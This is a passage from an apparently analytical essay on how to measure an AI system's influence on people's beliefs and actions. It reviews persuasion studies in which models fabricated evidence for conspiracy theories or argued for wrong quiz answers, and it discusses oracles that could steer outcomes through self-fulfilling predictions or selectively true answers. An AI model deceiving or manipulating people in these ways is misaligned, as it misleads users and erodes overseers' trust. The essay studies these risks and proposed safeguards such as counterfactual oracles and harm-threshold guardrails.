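The result also depends on whether we measure what people believe or what they are willing to say. Costello and colleagues asked the people who talked to the newer models to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to post it. Arguments against the theories lowered the share of people who would post in support of them by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against them by 22.2 points. Arguments for the theories raised the share who would post in support by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither result was quite statistically significant. Gemini produced no significant change. Nobody published the posts, but participants seem to have been more cautious about passing on a doubtful theory than about starting to believe it.

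### Do the false claims do the persuading?

A persuasive AI system may make many false claims that are not the reason it persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. An AI system also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and on a sample, its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

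The checker rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. The most persuasive instruction, to provide a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. But with this instruction, only 62 per cent of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

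The most persuasive set-ups moved opinions by 15.9 points. Their models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate, across all set-ups. The most persuasive set-ups therefore made about seven times as many inaccurate claims as average, but also more than three times as many accurate ones. Either increase could explain why they were more persuasive.

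Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate the two. They told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also compared all the set-ups and, after controlling for the total number of claims, found no evidence that more inaccurate claims made a set-up more persuasive.

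The result suggests that false claims persuade people about as much as accurate ones do, and that being false doesn't make them more persuasive. Suppose two set-ups each produce ten claims, but one produces three more false claims than the other, and so three fewer accurate ones. If the two are equally persuasive, the false claims have worked as well as the accurate claims they replaced.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, supports this reading. It compared several AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The AI systems moved people's political opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, and it made only about 12 checkable claims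 per conversation instead of 37.

Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. The number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent, although it should have been the better predictor if only accurate claims persuaded people. Listeners also didn't seem to notice inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

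The researchers did not vary accuracy alone in either study, so persuaders who made more claims may have been more convincing for other reasons. We also can't tell from these studies whether people are easier to persuade of truths than of falsehoods, because the opinions were about what the government should do and mostly had no correct answer.

The instruction to use only accurate arguments, in the third row of the table, was a more direct test. It reduced GPT-4o's effect from 11.9 points to 4.6 when the model argued for conspiracy theories, but made little difference when the model argued against them. About half of the reduction came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which GPT-4o didn't really make the case for the theory. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the others, it was still only 64 per cent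 as persuasive as it was without the instruction.

So lying does seem to have helped GPT-4o promote conspiracy theories. This fits with the political studies if false claims are useful mainly where accurate ones are scarce. A model can find plenty of true claims for or against a tax, but it may soon run out of true claims that suggest the moon landing was faked.

Other results from the same experiments make it less clear how much the lies contributed. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.9 points on average, and by 11.5 points in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, but Gemini raised belief less. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate may also have made it argue less forcefully, which would have reduced its effect even if its lies had contributed nothing.

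These experiments show that a model can promote a false conclusion with mostly accurate claims. It can select suggestive facts and leave out the context, much as M misleads the driver with a true remark about a toll booth. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to correct.

### What weakens a false answer

General warnings didn't prevent any of these effects. The quiz takers knew that their partner's advice "may or may not be helpful", and the consent form for the conspiracy experiments stated that the information might be inaccurate. The effects might have been larger without these warnings, but neither study included an unwarned group. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

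Experience seems to help more. With each question in the quiz, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer. Their willingness to follow it towards right answers didn't fall significantly. Liu and colleagues also found that once people had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice, good or bad, 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise.

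Those people may have known more about the quiz subjects and so needed less advice. But the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference (59.1 and 60.0 per cent), which suggests that people had learned something about Claude in particular. They could learn this only because they already knew some of the answers. A driver who knows nothing about the bridges would have no reason to distrust F until she had driven to A.

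Prior knowledge doesn't always protect people, though. Danry and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. People rated their own knowledge, so the ratings may partly reflect overconfidence. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking made no significant difference. Bad logic did weaken the explanations, and people rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation didn't support its conclusion than when it did.

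Some characteristics make people harder to persuade of anything. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, both towards and away from conspiracy theories. Frequent users changed theirs less, so they were less likely to pick up a false theory but also less likely to give one up. Being harder to persuade in general would be a poor defence for someone who usually gets good answers.

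### After a correction

All the participants who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI system might have deceived them. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. One participant had started at 49 out of 100 on the theory that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o made up evidence for the theory, and fell to 10 after the correction.

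Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections more than reversed the effect of the false arguments. On average, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, leaving them 3.2 points below.

That is right if we compare people with their own starting points. But people who heard only arguments against their theory ended up 12.1 points below where they started in the first experiment and 12.9 points below in the second. Those who heard the false case and then the correction still believed their theory more than this group did. The false arguments may have had a lasting effect. But the second conversation was a different task, since it dealt with particular false claims and may have left any misleading true ones unanswered.

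These were also unusually favourable conditions for a correction. It came immediately, addressed what each person had just heard, and followed an admission that the source might have lied. Outside an experiment, many people who get a false answer never see a correction, and those who do may see it weeks later. The researchers didn't follow up with participants to check whether the correction's effect lasted.

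A person can also accept a correction and still be influenced by the false claim, as people were by the discredited political information in Emily Thorson's 2016 study. Costello and colleagues asked only about belief in the theory after the correction. Their measure wouldn't detect whether someone who stopped believing that the government sprays chemicals from planes still trusted the government less than before hearing the claim.

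The effects of persuasion fade considerably even without any correction. In the 2025 political study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI systems' average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Neither study separated people who had heard accurate claims from those who had heard false ones, so we don't know which claims' effects fade faster.

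Persuasion that later fades can still affect what people do straight away. In another experiment in the 2026 paper, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave 21 pence more on average than those who had talked about something unrelated. About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate, but people had already given money the first time.

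## Which account a measure of influence needs

To measure the AI fundraiser's influence, researchers only had to count the money people gave. They didn't need to know whether its claims were true. A measure that counted only true information would have left out any donations that false claims brought in. The general argument goes like this:

1. An influence measure must register the changes that answers make in what people believe or do.
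2. False answers make such changes.
3. On a veridical account, false answers carry no information.
4. Therefore, the amount of information on a veridical account can't be an influence measure.

The experiments with wrong quiz answers and conspiracy theories leave little doubt about the second step. The third step needs a qualification on Dretske's account, because F ("A is open") can carry some information about the bridges, but when A is shut, F can't carry the information that A is open.

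Someone who accepts the truth requirement has a good reply. Floridi agrees that semantic content can be false and that people act on it. He can say that the driver heard false content, believed it and drove to A, but that this doesn't make the content information. An evaluator could then measure the influence of all content and use the word "information" only for content that is true.

This reply seems right, and the argument doesn't refute the truth requirement. But the argument does show that a system that gives people little information in Floridi's sense may still influence them a lot. An evaluator still needs a way to measure the influence of content, and a neutral account doesn't automatically provide one.

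### The five answers on five scales

Probability moved is the total probability that an answer shifts from some possibilities to others in a hearer's mind. We can calculate it by adding up the increases, or by halving the sum of all the changes:

probability moved = ½ × Σ |probability after − probability before|

The measure of influence ranges from 0, when the hearer's beliefs don't change, to 1. The driver who knows that the system is right 85 per cent of the time raises the probability of the bridge it names from 0.25 to 0.85, so the measure is 0.60 for both T and F.

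We have to stipulate how she responds to the other answers. We assume that she fully believes V, ignores X, and is more cautious about M than the driver in the earlier example, so her probability for A rises only to 0.55 and each of the others falls to 0.15. For Dretske's definition, we also assume that the system gives V only when D is shut and M only when the booth at A is staffed, and that staff sit in these booths only when a bridge is closed.

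| Answer | cont | What it tells her about the bridges (Dretske) | Information (Floridi) | Truth gain (bits) | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: "B is open." | 0.75 | Nothing | Yes | +1.77 | 0.60 |
| F: "A is open." | 0.75 | Nothing | No | −2.32 | 0.60 |
| V: "A, B or C is open." | 0.25 | D is shut | Yes | +0.42 | 0.25 |
| X: "A is open and A is not open." | 1 | Nothing | No | 0 | 0 |
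| M: "The toll booth at A is staffed today." | 0 | A is shut | Yes | −0.74 | 0.30 |

The content measure, cont, doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, but it also doesn't take the hearer into account. As a result, it gives the highest score to the answer the driver ignores and a score of zero to an answer that sends her to the wrong bridge.

Dretske's definition gives a stranger result for M, which carries the information that A is shut but makes her think A is probably open. She could have used that information only if she had known why the booth was staffed.

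Skyrms's total information is neutral and takes the hearer into account. It gives 1.15 bits to T and F, 0.42 to V, 0.29 to M and 0 to X, so it would be a reasonable alternative, although it ranks V above M. Probability moved is easier to interpret, because it equals the largest change in the probability she gives to any statement about which bridge is open. For example, M raises her probability that A is open by 0.30 and changes no other such probability by more. Skyrms's total also becomes infinite if she comes to believe something she had given zero probability.

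Probability moved has its own drawbacks. F moves twice as much probability as M, but she drives to A after either one, so an evaluator who cares about traffic should also count how many drivers change their destination. The score also depends on what she has already heard. If two independent systems with the same record both tell her that B is open, the first answer scores 0.60 and the second only 0.14.

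### Why one number is not enough

Probability moved measures how far an answer moved people, but it can't distinguish T from F. Truth gain can, because it measures whether the answer moved people towards the truth. It therefore seems best to report both. We can test this proposal by checking what goes wrong when we report only one.

A cap on how far an answer may shift a driver's beliefs penalises the most useful answers. Suppose a regulator tries to limit influence by forbidding any shift greater than 0.50. The rule blocks T as well as F, but M, which misleads the driver, is well within the limit. The system could comply by becoming less accurate. If it were right only 75 per cent of the time, and drivers knew this, its answers would shift their beliefs by exactly 0.50. If it were always right and drivers trusted it completely, every answer would shift their beliefs by 0.75 and break the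 rule.

A truth score alone has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a large change in belief. The answer that left the driver with 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B had a truth gain of almost zero, although it sent her to A. The probability moved was 0.50. True remarks could have the same effect.

Even together, the two numbers can fail to distinguish one true answer from another. "A or B is open" and "B or C is open" are both true, and if she believes either one, it moves 0.50 and has a truth gain of 1 bit. But the first leaves A as a possible destination, while the second leaves C. If the system's owner has a café at A, they may care a good deal which answer drivers hear. An evaluator should therefore record where the probability went, as in Skyrms's list of changes, and check whether the same bridge keeps gaining.

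Keeping the numbers separate also helps because they become available at different times. An evaluator can ask drivers what they believe before and after an answer and calculate the size of the shift the same day. The evaluator can't calculate the truth gain until someone has checked the bridges, and a forecast may take years to check. In the meantime, the evaluator can start by checking the answers that moved people most. Questions about what a government should do often have no agreed answer, so the size of the shift may be all we can measure for them.

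An evaluator should also calculate both numbers for each person before averaging them. If half the drivers hear T and half hear F, their average belief rises to 0.45 for each of A and B and falls to 0.05 for each of C and D. That average shifts by only 0.40, although each driver's beliefs moved by 0.60.

### Answers that make themselves true

So far, the system's answer has not affected which bridge is open. Suppose instead that all four bridges are closed overnight, and each morning the road authority opens the one with the longest queue. The system answers "A will be open", drivers queue at A, and the authority opens A. The answer is true, and it gets the same scores as T. But the same answer about B, C or D would also have come true. All four answers meet the truth requirement, and the system's choice among them determines which bridge opens.

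*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, covers predictions that can change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who believed that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Three scholars later replied that at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

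Whether accuracy limits a forecaster's influence depends on how strongly people respond. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a simple model in which an event's probability drifts towards the forecast:

resulting probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original probability

Suppose bridge A originally has a 0.2 chance of opening and α is 0.5. A forecast of 0.8 raises the chance to 0.5, so the forecast is too high but still has a large effect. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.2, which changes nothing, so requiring accuracy also prevents the forecaster from influencing the event. But if α is 1, as with the queues, every forecast matches the resulting chance, and requiring accuracy doesn't limit the forecaster's influence.

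An accurate forecast can have more influence than an inaccurate one. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) trained a small neural network to act as an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, and predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the oracle published a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. For the forecast to come true, the oracle would have had to predict 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That accurate forecast would have raised the profit by 4.5, compared with 1.8 for the inaccurate forecast of 6.

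This gives developers a reason not to reward a system for accuracy alone. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that doing so gives an oracle an incentive to make the world more predictable, including by making self-fulfilling prophecies.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual" oracle to remove this incentive. At random, the system occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for any answer that people read, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the experiment, its error fell to zero for the hidden answers but not for the published ones.

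According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), this design removes the oracle's incentive to influence the actual world. The oracle still influences it, since publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. This limits information in something like Shannon's sense. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so it is unlikely to contain instructions for taking over a computer. But one bit is enough to determine which of two bridges opens. They write that the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, and so is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

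Warnings present the reverse problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If a system warns that B will be jammed at noon, drivers may avoid it and leave it clear. A truth score based on the traffic at noon would then count the warning as false, even though it helped drivers avoid a jam.

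These cases need a comparison with what would have happened without the answer. We can use the same formula for probability moved, but apply it to the outcome instead of the driver's beliefs. If each bridge had an equal chance of opening before the system named A, and A was then certain to open, the answer moved 0.75 of the probability in the world, compared with 0.60 in the driver's mind. An evaluator could estimate this by withholding answers on randomly chosen days, much as the counterfactual oracle's training does, and comparing the outcomes with those on other days. The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that forecasters can always make predictions that shape outcomes and are still well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. But such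 predictions are "not always desirable".

### Hearers who know how far to trust a system

Hearers can also be well calibrated, meaning that their trust matches the system's record. The system then can't raise the driver's average belief in a particular falsehood. Suppose each bridge is the open one on a quarter of days. The 85 per cent system then names bridge A on a quarter of days, and her probability for A rises to 0.85. On the other days, it falls to 0.05. Her average probability for A is 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.25, the same as before she heard the answer.

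*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the general form of this result. If a hearer understands how a speaker's messages depend on the facts, and updates correctly, her expected posterior equals her prior. The paper also proves that this is the only restriction on how a speaker can change her beliefs. Individual falsehoods can still mislead her, but the other messages offset them on average.

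This average doesn't measure influence, or the 85 per cent system would have none. But it does show that a speaker can systematically steer people towards a falsehood only if they trust the speaker more than its record justifies. Suppose the system answers "A is open" every day, while the driver still thinks it is right 85 per cent of the time. Her probability for A is then 0.85 every day, although A is open on only a quarter of them. If she knew that the answer never changed, it wouldn't move her at all.

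A mistaken prior has a different effect from misplaced trust. Suppose A is open on 40 per cent of days and each other bridge on 20 per cent, but the driver starts each day with a probability of 0.25 for each bridge. She knows that the system names the open bridge 85 per cent of the time. The system will name A on 37 per cent of days, and her average probability for A after hearing its answer will be about 0.35. Her beliefs therefore move on average, but from 0.25 towards the real frequency of 0.40.

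*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* gives a general version of this. When two people disagree, each expects further evidence, on average, to bring the other's beliefs closer to her own. If one of them has the right prior, she is right to expect this. But Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give conditions under which a speaker can gain from persuasion for almost every pair of priors, even where he couldn't gain if both started with the same one.

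### Steering a calibrated hearer with honest reports

A speaker can also systematically change what a calibrated hearer does. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, and the judge wants to give the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the results honestly.

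Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With an investigation that always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent, so when the judge hears this result, the probability of guilt is exactly 1/2. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the two verdicts seem equally good, so she convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

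The two-number proposal doesn't do very well here. The prosecutor's investigation has an average truth gain of +0.28 bits and moves belief by 0.24 on average, while the fully revealing investigation has a truth gain of +0.88 bits and moves belief by 0.42. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as an investigator who reveals everything, yet by these numbers he seems to have less influence and to use it in the same direction.

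He can do this because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when the probability of guilt reaches 1/2, and he raises her belief only to that point. Her verdicts don't become more accurate. She is right about 70 per cent of defendants, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. More accurate beliefs can therefore fail to help the person who holds them, and an evaluator who measures only beliefs would miss both the extra convictions and the lack of benefit.

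An evaluator can fix this by recording what people do as well as what they believe, and comparing their actions with what they would have done after other honest reports. In the bridge example, the evaluator could count how many drivers go to the owner's café after getting the answers the system chooses, and how many go after getting a plain list of open bridges.

The example also works only if the prosecutor can't hide or change a result once he has it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank that may lack full credibility, and finds that its messages are less persuasive when the bank is weaker. Similarly, the calibrated driver gives less weight to a source she knows is unreliable. But the quiz takers in the previous section learned only slowly when to distrust Claude, so a company can't assume that its users are well calibrated. It could ask them how often they think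 the system is right and compare their answers with the system's record.

### Does an honest AI system have limited influence?

If false answers were the only way to steer people, a system that tried only to be truthful would be safe in this respect. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain what it observes and estimate the probabilities of possible answers, without goals of its own. However, they don't treat truthful answers as a limit on influence. They accept that answers affect the world because people act on them, and that several predictions might each come true if the system made them, which would leave it free to choose between self-fulfilling prophecies.

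A question with an impossible condition causes a related problem. It leads to the same division by zero as X, so any answer satisfies the rules. For the driver this was merely unhelpful, but Bengio and colleagues worry that a system with a hidden goal could use that freedom to choose answers that influence people. They therefore want to ensure that questions are consistent. They also suggest asking the system what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, and using a second copy of the system to check whether revealing the answer might cause harm.

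In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal mathematically. They define "honest" as calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so an honest answer can be mistaken, and F could come from an honest system with poor data. If there are several self-fulfilling predictions, the software that releases the answers has to choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which one makes a harmful event least likely.

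The system also has a guardrail, which is in effect an influence measure for one outcome. The developers name a harmful event, H. For each answer, the system estimates the probability of H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. The score is the increase in log-odds:

score = ln(odds of H if released) − ln(odds of H if withheld)

A negative result counts as zero. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. For example, let H be a queue that blocks the ambulance station beside bridge A. If an answer raises the probability of H from 1 to 2 per cent, its score is about 0.70. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true. The answer "A is open" could send as many cars past the station when A is open as when it is shut, and it would get the same score in both cases.

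This seems like the right way to treat truth in a measure of harm. It is also narrower than the two-number proposal, because an answer could change a million people's beliefs and still score zero if the change didn't make H more likely. Someone has to name the harm in advance, and the estimates come from the same system that produces the answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous errors would have to fit together across many questions, and that training gives the system no reward for producing them. Their result depends on assumptions that nobody has yet shown to hold for a real system.

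Small effects can also add up. A thousand answers might each raise the log-odds of H by less than the threshold but together raise them a great deal. The 2026 proposal therefore has a separate limit for everything the system releases. The same precaution would make sense for beliefs, because a driver who hears many slightly misleading answers about A may end up as confident as one who hears F.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes the main benefit of the Scientist AI as removing incentives to manipulate people or gain influence, and recommends combining it with independent checks and operational controls. That combination seems sensible, since the counterfactual oracle also had no incentive to change companies' profits but changed them anyway.

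Withholding an answer isn't always safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that little happens when the system gives no answer, and note that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. A driver who gets no answer still has to choose a bridge, and if she guesses, she will find it closed three times out of four.
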